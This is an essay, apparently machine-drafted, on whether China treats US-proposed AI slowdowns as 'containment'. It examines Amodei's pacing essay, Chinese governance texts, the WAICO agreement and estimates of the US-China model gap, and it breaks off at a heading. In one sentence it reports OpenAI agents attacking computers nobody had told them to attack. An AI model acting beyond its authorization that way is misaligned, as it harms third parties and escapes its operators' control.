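# Will China Stop Treating AI Restraint as Containment as It Nears the Frontier?

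## What does it mean to call AI restraint containment?

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling on developers to slow down. The next day the Global Times, a tabloid run by the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, called it a "Cold War playbook" against China, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026).

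Restraint means any deliberate limit on building or releasing advanced AI. The containment framing is the claim that people who propose restraint intend to keep China behind, or that their proposals would have that effect regardless of intent. This framing matters because an American slowdown has little point if Chinese developers carry on. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If Beijing objects to restraint mainly because Chinese companies are behind, its objection should weaken as they catch up, but it may change very little if the reason is distrust of Washington.

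The frontier is the capability of the best AI models at a given date. It moves, so a country's developers can improve fast without getting any closer to it. The gap is how far the best Chinese model trails the best American one, and analysts state it either as a difference in test scores or as a number of months. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a Global Times article, cites a score difference of 2.7 percent from Stanford University's AI Index. The six months mentioned above is an estimate of time, and there is no fixed rate for converting between the two measures. Parity is a gap too small to matter for the purpose in question. The same gap may be too small to matter to a firm that wants a cheap assistant for its customers but large enough to matter to a military planner. Two countries can also have equally good models while one owns far more of the computing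 power for building the next ones.

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers its developer adjusts in training, and they determine how the model responds. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and adapt the model. Two Chinese models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, are open-weight. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access to the model. The difference matters for restraint because a company can switch off a closed model, but nobody can recall the copies of an open one. Closed models can still be copied in another way, through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. American officials accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba of distilling American models, and Beijing replies that the whole industry does it, according to ABC Color's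 *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026).

Developers need thousands of specialised chips to train a frontier model. Under American export controls, a seller needs a licence from the US government to ship the most powerful of these chips, or the machines for making them, to China. Washington began with restrictions on single firms, then restricted the computing hardware for frontier AI in general in October 2022 and added further restrictions in 2023 and 2024 (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*). The American chipmaker Nvidia designed weaker chips that it could still sell to Chinese customers. DeepSeek used one of these, the H800, for its V3 and R1 models; Washington later required licences for another, the H20. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push from both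 parties in Congress for stricter controls in the year-end defence bill.

### Three kinds of restraint

A mutual limit is a cap or slowdown that binds both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, drafted one in November 2025. Neither government took part, and the researchers concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until someone knows how to do it safely, which they think could take decades.

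The mechanism is fairly simple to state. Washington and Beijing would lead a coalition of states and sit together on its executive council. The council would limit the amount of arithmetic that goes into training a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. A run of between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and anything smaller would need neither. This is a low ceiling. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so companies in both countries have already gone over it. To catch cheats, the coalition would find the world's existing AI chips, follow new ones from the factory, and inspect what they were doing. Nobody could keep a cluster of more than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. (Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.)

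A denial measure keeps another state from getting chips, models or know-how. Chip controls are the standard example, but Washington has also tried to deny access to finished models. In June 2026 it told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no practical way to check its users' nationality and took both models offline everywhere, according to *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, a commentary by Wang and Zhang (2026) in the state newspaper China Daily.

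Risk management is cooperation on incidents, testing or human control that does not change the pace of development. The two governments' plan to hold talks on frontier AI risks in mid-September 2026 is an example. In *特朗普 2.0 时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段* ("The new stage of the US–China AI contest in the Trump 2.0 period"), the Chinese scholars Lu and Cai (2025) find considerable scope, even amid the rivalry, for the two countries to cooperate on safety governance, international standards and stopping the spread of AI weapons. They recommend focusing on crisis management in security matters.

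In practice, people propose these measures together. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean giving companies time to make their models safe and outside evaluators time to confirm it, without halting training. He wants companies in democracies to agree on limits among themselves and governments to seek coordination with China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes his options for that coordination, which range from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The ban is risk management and the pause is a mutual limit. But he also backs chip controls, tighter security against the theft of weights and a crackdown on distillation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists these as his conditions for keeping China from overtaking. Because these are denial measures, a Chinese reader who calls the essay containment has a good case about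 the chip controls, but a much weaker one about the pause.

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty also has an element of containment, because its means of enforcement include export controls on AI chips and the inputs for making them. China would help decide who got chips if it joined, but the controls could be applied to China if it stayed out. The treaty would then look to Beijing like a larger version of the rules it already resents.

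### The Chinese word

The Chinese term usually translated as "containment" is 遏制 (*èzhì*), which means to check something or hold it down. A government can *èzhì* inflation or an epidemic. It is also the Chinese name for the American policy of containing the Soviet Union, so in foreign affairs it implies a target and a hostile purpose. The ordinary word for "restriction" or "limit", 限制 (*xiànzhì*), implies neither. A state can put a *xiànzhì* on itself or share one with a rival. The Chinese name for the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in which Washington and Moscow negotiated caps on each other's missiles, includes *xiànzhì*.

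Chinese commentators can treat restriction and containment as one thing. HK01's *Anthropic籲放緩AI發展 環時：美國「科技右翼」端出冷戰劇本*, a Hong Kong news site's summary of the Global Times commentary, describes Amodei's proposals on chips, distillation and weights as "restriction and containment measures". English translation blurs the distinction further. HK01 uses *èzhì* for what the Americans want to do to Chinese AI, while the Reuters story in The Straits Times uses "curb" and Qi's article uses "contain". Searching only English texts for "containment" will therefore miss some uses of the Chinese term.

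The label predates the dispute over Amodei's essay. In May 2025 a China Daily editorial, *US should cease measures aimed at curbing China's high-tech progress* (2025), described chip controls as part of a "long-term containment" of Chinese high technology. The introduction to Guancha.cn's interview with a Fudan University scholar, *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), traces a single campaign from the first Trump administration's blacklisting of Huawei, through Joe Biden's export policy, to reports that Washington was weighing a ban on Chinese models. A reader with that history in mind will probably see a call for a slowdown as the next step in that campaign. Jin and colleagues, most of them at American universities, also use "technological containment" as their ordinary term for the chip controls.

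Chinese officials can also object on the ground of development rights, the claim that every state is entitled to develop and use AI and that rules must not obstruct this. An official can reject a cap on that ground and still accept that whoever proposed it meant well.

### Three claims in one

Someone who calls a proposed limit on AI "containment" is claiming that the proposer wants to keep China behind, that the limit would keep China behind, and that China should therefore refuse it. Any of these claims can be true while the others are false.

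Amodei's own words support part of the Chinese critics' case about his motives. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* quotes him as writing that his measures on China would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes a sequel of 30 November, in which he wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". These statements settle the question of motive for the denial measures but not for the slowdown, for which he gives other reasons: AI systems have begun to help build their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that nobody had told them to attack.

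Amodei's critics disagree about his motives. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the Global Times that Amodei wants to shield his company from Chinese open models, a commercial motive that would apply to a rival from any country. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Qi that American firms want everyone else to slow down while they keep going, and that none of them will really slow down. Amodei has since said that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The delay is short and the report comes from the company itself, but it is some evidence against Ma's claim.

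The claim about effect, that restraint would hold China back, can be tested without knowing anyone's motives. Scher and colleagues accept the loss of the American technological lead as one of the drawbacks of their draft, which suggests they are not trying to keep China behind. It is less clear that the draft would end that lead. It bans new training but leaves existing models in use, so the country with the better models at signing would keep them, and a large gap might last for some time. A well-meant cap could therefore hold China back, as critics fear. Measures intended to hold China back can also fail to do so. Washington meant the chip controls to slow China, and they did raise the cost and uncertainty of building AI there. But Jin and colleagues find that around major American policy moves, Chinese developers turned to open-weight models and tools much more than American developers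 did. They present this as an association, not proof of cause, but it is enough to show that intending to hold China back does not guarantee that result.

Even if the other two claims hold, it does not follow that China should refuse a limit. China might gain from one that a rival proposed in bad faith, if it also reduced a danger to Chinese people or if Beijing could get chips in exchange. It might also refuse a limit that was fair in every respect. The Global Times commentary is less absolute on this than its Cold War language suggests. As HK01 summarises it, the Global Times argued that controlling the pace loses its meaning if China is shut out. That is an objection to exclusion, and it does not settle whether the newspaper would accept a pace that China had helped to set. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, criticised the essay in the same newspaper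 but still said that safety rules should not be entirely zero-sum.

### How to tell whether China has moved

A four-step scale makes it possible to say how far China's position has shifted, provided the tests for each step are fixed beforehand.

| Step | Words that would count | Acts that would count |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting limits | An official calls a slowdown containment, or rules out any cap on Chinese AI | China declines talks, or blocks a text that contains a limit |
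| Accepting risk talks | An official names a shared danger, such as loss of human control, as a subject for talks with Washington | Delegations meet, open a channel for incidents or exchange test results |
| Accepting limits on conditions | An official names a cap that China would join and the price, such as equal duties or an end to chip controls | Negotiators work on a draft that contains both the cap and the conditions |
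| Proposing or enforcing limits | Beijing puts forward a cap of its own, with a threshold or a date | China signs a binding cap, admits inspectors, or stops a training run or a release to keep within a limit |

A ministry's statement is better evidence of policy than a tabloid's, provided it addresses the question at issue. The experts in Qi's article saw a shared American push to contain China. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman whom Qi quotes on the same slowdown debate, deplored "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and asked for open and inclusive development. He did not mention containment in that passage. China's commerce ministry accused Washington that month of trying to monopolise computing power, but it was answering the charge of distillation, so its statement is little evidence of how Beijing would receive a mutual limit.

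Words and acts need separate entries because they can sit on different steps at the same time. In mid-September 2026 the Global Times was calling a slowdown a Cold War plot while the two governments were planning talks on frontier AI risks, according to a Reuters story that reported both. Someone who followed only the editorials would have put China on the bottom step and missed the preparations for the next one. It is just as easy to read too much into softer language. A spokesman can drop the word *èzhì* in the week before a summit and speak warmly of common safety without committing his government to anything. He can also withdraw those words a week later, whereas admitting inspectors to a data centre is much harder to reverse. Leaders may soften their language to prepare the public for a concession, or they may offer softer language instead of one, and only the record of acts will show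 which.

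## What has China officially proposed?

The Chinese government has set out its position on international AI rules mainly in four texts. Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, at a forum for the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted China's resolution on AI capacity, meaning the skills, data and computing power a country needs to use AI. A Global AI Governance Action Plan followed in July 2025, and Xi gave a speech on the subject at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. China (2025) filed the Initiative and the Action Plan with a UN commission on science and technology in Chinese and English. Neither Chinese original contains the word *èzhì* ("containment").

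### Obstruction

In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China objected to containment without using the word. It opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries" in their AI development. It also opposed disrupting the global AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The Initiative named no country, but the United States had restricted exports of hardware for frontier AI to China a year earlier.

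The Chinese text is narrower than the English translation. Both sentences contain the adverb 恶意 (*èyì*), "maliciously", which the translators left out. The omission hardly changes the sentence about exclusive groups, since people who form a group to obstruct someone already intend to do so. It changes the supply chain sentence more. In English, Beijing objects to anyone who disrupts the chain by unilateral measures, while in Chinese it objects to those who cut the chain maliciously. One adverb can't support much of a conclusion, because Beijing decides for itself whose measures are malicious. But in both languages Beijing objects to "exclusive" groups and "unilateral" measures, and a cap that China had negotiated and signed would be neither exclusive nor unilateral.

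Beijing could also set the complaint aside when it wanted American support. The UN General Assembly adopted *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) without a vote on 1 July, with more than 140 sponsors and US backing, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said he appreciated the American role and looked forward to more cooperation. He also strongly criticised a US Treasury proposal, made ten days earlier, to restrict American investment in Chinese AI.

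Beijing opposes nobody in the thirteen points of its 2025 Action Plan. It comes closest to its old complaint when it calls for states to "reduce and remove technology barriers", without saying who put them up. It also asked for the open flow of "non-sensitive" technology resources, and by adding that qualifier it conceded that a state may keep some technology to itself. Harsher language continued elsewhere. *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026) quotes an October 2025 article in which Luo Shixiong, a Chinese consul general in Russia, accused some Western countries of "technological hegemony" and of digging a technological "moat".

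By July 2026, opposition had returned to statements by China's top leadership, in a milder form. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, called on countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". Ng and Chan (2026), in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, read this as a rebuke to Washington for its curbs on sharing technology. Xi mentioned the United States only once, as the country where scholars first proposed the idea of artificial intelligence. He objected to a justification for restrictions and left open the possibility that some security concerns are real.

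The audiences are at least as good an explanation for the softer wording as China's narrower gap with the frontier, even though Chinese models improved enormously between 2023 and 2026. Beijing published the Action Plan on the day it invited other countries to join a new organisation, and Xi spoke to foreign delegations the day after 29 states founded it.

### Safety

The Chinese word 安全 (*ānquán*) can mean safety or security, and China's official translations render it inconsistently. The Initiative's English version gives equal emphasis to "development and security", while the Action Plan's has a point on "AI safety". The English version of a capacity-building plan that China published in September 2024 translates the single word as "safety and security". A Chinese official who calls for *ānquán* may therefore be worried about a model that escapes its operators, a leak of personal data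 or a threat to political order, and it is not always clear from the English which one is meant.

Even so, the 2023 text is fairly specific about technical safety. Beijing proposed testing and assessing AI by level of risk, managing riskier systems more strictly, and making sure people can review, monitor and trace AI. It wanted developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It also urged major countries to take a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI, which is about as close as the Initiative comes to calling for restraint.

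The 2025 plan proposes more mechanisms, including emergency response, sharing information about threats, and platforms on which countries would recognise each other's safety tests. It lists controllability among its goals but omits the earlier sentence about human control. Xi restored that sentence in 2026 and added a warning that governments must keep refining their measures "to forestall loss of control". This statement by the head of state is stronger than what Beijing said about advanced AI in either earlier text.

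All of these statements are about managing risk, and Beijing never names an amount of computing power or a level of capability at which anyone should stop. Xi compared AI to a fine horse that China wants to gallop "with both speed and stability", so he wasn't calling for slower development.

### Development

China asserts development rights most plainly in the Initiative, which declares that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, "should have equal rights to develop and use AI". In the General Assembly the next year, China used this right as the basis for requests for help. JURIST's *UN General Assembly adopts draft resolution to bridge AI gap* (2024) lists knowledge sharing, public and private funding, and help building capacity, along with a demand that AI systems be ethical and respect human rights.

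The Action Plan does not repeat the sentence about equal rights, but China's partners expressed similar views that summer in two statements that Wang quotes. The leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, called "digital sovereignty and the right to development" the key to global AI governance. The members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic bloc in Eurasia, affirmed an equal right to develop AI.

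Xi's 2026 speech was mostly about what China would supply. He promised that over five years China would give developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars, set up cooperation centres with six regional groupings, and provide an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. He said the purpose was to prevent "new historical injustice in AI". That phrase links access to AI with the history of colonialism and industrialisation, so a government that has used it will be wary of any rule that seems to freeze today's ranking of countries.

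### Declarations signed and declined

China has also signed texts that others drafted. In November 2023 the British government held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where China joined the United States, the European Union and other governments in signing the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to identify shared risks, build a common scientific understanding of them and keep meeting, but did not commit to limiting any model.

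At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed a statement agreeing to work on thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. China took part in the summit but did not sign the statement. In Paris in February 2025, it signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI that the United States and Britain refused to sign. The Paris declaration dealt mainly with access, trust and sustainability, and also contained no cap.

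China signed two declarations that set no limits for frontier models and did not join a third in which governments promised to start setting them. One abstention is weak evidence of a policy, but it is consistent with the absence of such limits in Beijing's own texts.

Wang, writing for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, explains China's abstentions differently, arguing that Beijing often avoids commitments at meetings convened by others. In September 2024 it did not sign the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, and it declined to endorse a blueprint for military AI that dozens of countries supported in Seoul. At a follow-up meeting in Spain in early 2026, neither China nor the United States joined the declaration on military AI. China did sign at Bletchley and Paris, where it was a guest, which counts against a simple version of Wang's explanation. The American refusal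 in Spain suggests that the strongest powers also avoid military agreements because they have the most to give up.

### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) described the plan the following June as a response to "the call of the Global South" for help in closing the digital divide. WAICO had little formal structure at that point. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, gave fifteen AI governance bodies and texts one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership, and WAICO scored one out of five.

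The same researchers, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also tried to measure each body's priorities. They scored the emphasis on several principles from 0 to 1, added the scores for sovereignty, development and openness, and subtracted those for rights and safety. WAICO scored +2, China's 2023 Initiative +1.5, the UN's own AI dialogue and scientific panel 0, the Bletchley summit −1 and the European Union's AI Act −2. They found no standing body other than WAICO that puts development first and admits any state without a test of values. The index is an imprecise measure of restraint because it combines safety with rights. A body with full marks for sovereignty, development and openness would score +2 with full marks for safety and none for rights, or the reverse.

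Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed WAICO's founding agreement for China on 16 July 2026, alongside representatives of 28 other states, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a briefing by a European project that tracks Chinese standards, lists all 37 signatories.

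| Region | Founding signatories, 16 July 2026 | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Russia, China, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Pakistan, Oman, Myanmar, Laos, Cambodia, Malaysia, Indonesia | Vietnam, Brunei, Iran |
| Africa | Algeria, Senegal, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Zambia, Mozambique, Lesotho, South Africa | Togo, Sudan, Tanzania |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
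| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

No member of the G7, the club of large Western economies and Japan, is on it. Neither is India, although it belongs to BRICS.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, goes through the agreement article by article. The members aim to make AI available to all, create an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment" for developing it, narrow the divide between countries, and deal with its risks together. The organisation deals only with civilian AI. Its functions include matching countries that need AI with those that supply it, training people, encouraging open-source work, and aligning national strategies, rules and technical standards.

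A Council of all members makes decisions, and a Secretariat in Shanghai carries them out. The Council seeks consensus first. If that fails, it can decide by a two-thirds vote of the members present and voting, provided two-thirds of all members are present. If all 37 signatories ratified the agreement, 25 would make a quorum, and 17 of those 25 could pass a decision. China has no veto under these rules. Members pay according to a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, and the Council may also accept money from companies, individuals and other governments. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, so WAICO could open with far fewer members than signatories. A member must give at least a year's notice before leaving.

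### Could WAICO limit frontier AI?

As Magliveras describes it, the agreement does not give the organisation power to license training runs, measure computing power, inspect data centres or punish a member. Scher and colleagues rely entirely on such powers for a mutual limit. A contributor to the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog had built on China's 2025 proposal to argue for a stronger WAICO, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance, but the signatories agreed only to coordinate.

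Members have agreed to align their "governance rules and technical standards", and Magliveras thinks WAICO could produce legally binding principles without another treaty. If he is right, the Council could in theory adopt a ceiling on training as a standard. China seems to have little reason to want one there. The ceiling would not bind the United States or its companies, and China is the only member whose own developers are close to the frontier, so in practice it would be chairing a discussion of how far to restrain them. The restriction to civilian AI would also leave out military systems, which would worry a rival most.

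WAICO's members could more easily agree on common tests, incident reports or rules for open-source releases, which could make AI safer. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert views from the Slovak research institute CEIAS, Veronika Blablová notes that some leading Chinese models resist misuse less well than comparable Western ones. She thinks WAICO could help if it encouraged more rigorous testing. That would be worthwhile, but it wouldn't change the pace of development.

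### The critics and the Chinese case

American critics tend to see these proposals as a bid for markets and influence. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes three routes by which Chinese rules could spread. Beijing submits large numbers of proposals to international standards bodies, including 505 to the two main ones in 2025. It signs regional agreements, such as a plan with Southeast Asian states for an AI safety network. And Chinese companies sell networks, data centres and models together, so a government that buys the equipment may find it convenient to adopt the rules that come with it. Wong and Fedasiuk count over $22 billion in Chinese investments and contracts in digital infrastructure abroad since 2017, across 106 countries.

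The rules they have in mind mostly concern content. A Chinese security standard, TC260-003, requires developers to sample 4,000 items from each source of training data and reject the source if more than five percent contain "illegal and negative" information, a category that includes much of what the Communist Party dislikes. Wong and Fedasiuk argue that if other countries copied the rule, American developers would have to build a separate model for each market, leave those markets, or censor their products, while Chinese developers would already comply.

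This is a plausible account of how influence might work, though the evidence for the later steps is thinner. Wong and Fedasiuk acknowledge that the volume of Chinese proposals may be gamesmanship and that Beijing's engagement may be largely for show. Their example of burdensome foreign rules is the European Union, where Apple and Meta delayed products, and their example of Chinese censorship driving out an American firm is Google's departure from China itself. They also write that the laboratories, safety assessments and datasets in the Action Plan risk excluding American competitors "by design". The plan's wording does not support this, since Beijing encourages "leading countries in AI" to set up joint laboratories and recognise each other's safety assessments. American companies could still lose out if Washington stayed away, which is why Wong and Fedasiuk want it to take part.

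Wong and Fedasiuk see Chinese governance proposals as a way to shut American firms out, much as the Global Times sees American safety proposals as a way to contain Chinese firms. Each side can point to officials or executives who openly want to win.

Wang objects on rights grounds, arguing that Beijing's framework puts the state first and makes no commitment to free expression or access to information, and that Chinese models carry this approach abroad. Her examples include a chatbot in Uganda, built on Alibaba's Qwen-3, that repeated Beijing's preferred account of China and softened criticism of Uganda's government. The Chinese texts support her view of the framework. In the Initiative, Beijing asks for respect for 人类权益, "the rights and interests of humanity", and avoids 人权, the ordinary term for human rights. Beijing also tells those who supply AI abroad to accept the legal jurisdiction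 of the countries they sell to, but the English version omits this clause.

But Beijing accepted stronger language when it had to negotiate. The 2024 UN General Assembly resolution it sponsored opens by recalling the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The proposals China writes alone on AI restraint are likewise an opening position, and the absence of a cap from them does not prove that Beijing would reject one in a negotiation if it got something in return.

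State media present China's case more favourably. In *Conflicting views*, an essay for China Daily, the Russian academics Khodachek and Leksyutina (2026) argue that China treats AI as a global public good and works through the United Nations, whereas Washington shares its most advanced AI within a circle of allies. Their example of the American approach is the Genesis Mission, a programme that combines data from national laboratories with private computing power and gives access to trusted researchers. They describe governance as a condition for progress that benefits everyone. The essay appeared before both of the American critiques, and it answers the charge of seeking influence better than the charge about rights. A country that offers training and open models to states that others ignore does widen participation, even if it gains influence by doing so, but the essay does not address censorship.

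### What leading a coalition does to the framing

WAICO gives China a reason to keep talking about containment. Xi presented it as an answer to the Global South, and some of its supporters contrast it with American policy. A Chinese institute summarised by PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* contrasts WAICO's open approach with an American path of export controls, small exclusive groups and technology blocs. If China recruits partners by telling them that America withholds technology and China shares it, they could see an agreement with Washington to limit AI as abandoning them. Blablová writes that WAICO may give China "a standing constituency for its UN positions", and China would have to keep those countries satisfied to retain their votes.

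At the Shanghai conference, Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power, according to Caixin Global. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan offered to host a regional office and called for a move beyond zero-sum competition. A cap on the largest training runs would take nothing from either country. Cambodia is not about to train a frontier model, and it might have less catching up to do if the frontier moved more slowly. Chip controls, however, can affect any country that wants to buy chips. Having these partners therefore makes it hard for Beijing to stop objecting to denial measures such as chip controls, but much easier to stop objecting to a mutual limit.

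A limit on releasing open-weight models would be a bigger sacrifice for China. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argues in the CEIAS collection that Beijing wants to make such models the global default, especially in countries where price matters more than small gains in test scores. In Shanghai, Guterres praised China's open models as valuable for the world. A rule that kept the most capable weights private would deprive China of the most attractive thing it offers its partners.

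Having its own venue could also make China more willing to accept limits on AI. Governments generally find it easier to accept rules they helped to write, and the Global Times objected to Amodei's plan partly because China would have no seat. In 2023 Beijing backed talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. Magliveras suggests that if the UN ever drafted a legal instrument, it could hardly ignore what WAICO had already produced. China could then enter negotiations with dozens of states supporting its wording, and it would have difficulty calling a limit in that wording containment.

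There is modest evidence that the coalition has influenced China's language, but the idea that ownership would make Beijing readier to accept limits is still speculative. China had more influence over WAICO's founding agreement than it is likely to have over any text it negotiates with Washington, yet the agreement sets no limit. The United States, which would be the other party to any mutual limit, is not a member, and there are no treaty talks at the UN. A cap is more likely to emerge from direct talks between Beijing and Washington.

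The Council has not yet shown how it will use its powers. It can set up working groups on any subject within its purposes, and one on weather warnings would fit the promises Xi made in Shanghai. If it set up a group on the risks of the most capable models and included Chinese developers, that would be the first sign that Beijing wants its own organisation to discuss limits on AI.

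## How close is China to the frontier?

In early October 2026, the best Chinese model scored about 3 percent below the best American one on LiveBench, a general test of language models. Estimates made that year put Chinese models three to eight months behind American ones, which is compatible with a small gap in scores.

### Differences in score

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, goes back furthest. The 2025 edition uses ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The best American model's rating was 9.3 percent above the best Chinese model's in January 2024 and 1.7 percent above it in February 2025, just after DeepSeek released R1. The 2026 edition puts the American lead at 2.7 percent (Caixin Global, 2026). If the two editions are comparable, China closed most of the gap during 2024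 and then stopped gaining.

A percentage is an odd way to compare Arena ratings, though, because the site calculates them from wins and losses, as in chess, and adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the percentage without changing which model beats which. The 1.7 percent lead was a little over 20 points, so voters preferred the American model about 53 times in 100.

Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, tracks the gap between US and Chinese models on LiveBench, which scores models on questions, puzzles and tasks. The gap was 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June, after averaging 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Bloomberg's analysts reported a gap of 3 percent on 5 October, just after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, which ranked sixth in the world. The Business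 Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) adds that only three of LiveBench's top fifteen models were Chinese, so the 3 percent figure reflects one very good model more than the Chinese industry as a whole. The state press was less careful, with China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) presenting the figure as the lowest on record.

Rankings change even faster than scores. Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many tests into one Intelligence Index, ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3 third in the world in July. By mid-September it was ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It fell because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models.

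### Months of lag

Evaluators can measure the gap in time by finding when American models first had the same ability as a given Chinese model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, does this. In April, CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro nine tests covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and concluded that it was about eight months behind American models.

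CAISI estimated V4 Pro's ability to be near that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. It used a method from school examinations that puts models on a single scale even if they were not all tested on the same benchmarks. The method assigns each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ). The function σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability matches difficulty. CAISI fitted this formula to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks and plotted each model's ability against its release date.

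DeepSeek itself estimated a slightly smaller gap, acknowledging in its technical report that V4 "trails state-of-the-art frontier models by approximately 3 to 6 months" (quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, 2026). The benchmark results DeepSeek chose to publish were more favorable and, by CAISI's reading, put V4 about level with American models only two months old.

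Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 8.7-point gap equals roughly seven and a half months of progress.

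Converting points into months doesn't always work. Epoch AI calculates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, a group that Chinese developers lead, have trailed the closed frontier by 8 points but only four months. At 14 points a year, 8 points should be about seven months. Part of the problem is that scores jump from one release to the next, so an American model seldom has exactly the same score as the Chinese one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that an evaluator can count from the nearest American model above, from the nearest one below, or from smooth curves drawn through each country's releases. The choice can easily change the estimate by a month or two.

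The best evidence that the lag shrank comes from the British government's AI Security Institute, because it reported comparable measurements for two periods. In July 2026 it estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. *Import AI 465* (Clark 2026) reports that on 70 narrow tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed most like Claude Opus 4.6, which was released 4.3 months earlier, while DeepSeek V4 Pro fell between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, released in August and November 2025. It also reports a slightly longer lag on exercises that require a long chain of steps. Hacking is only one field, and an unusual one, but these estimates suggest that open-weight models gained two or three months on closed ones in about a year.

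### How a 3 percent gap can be several months

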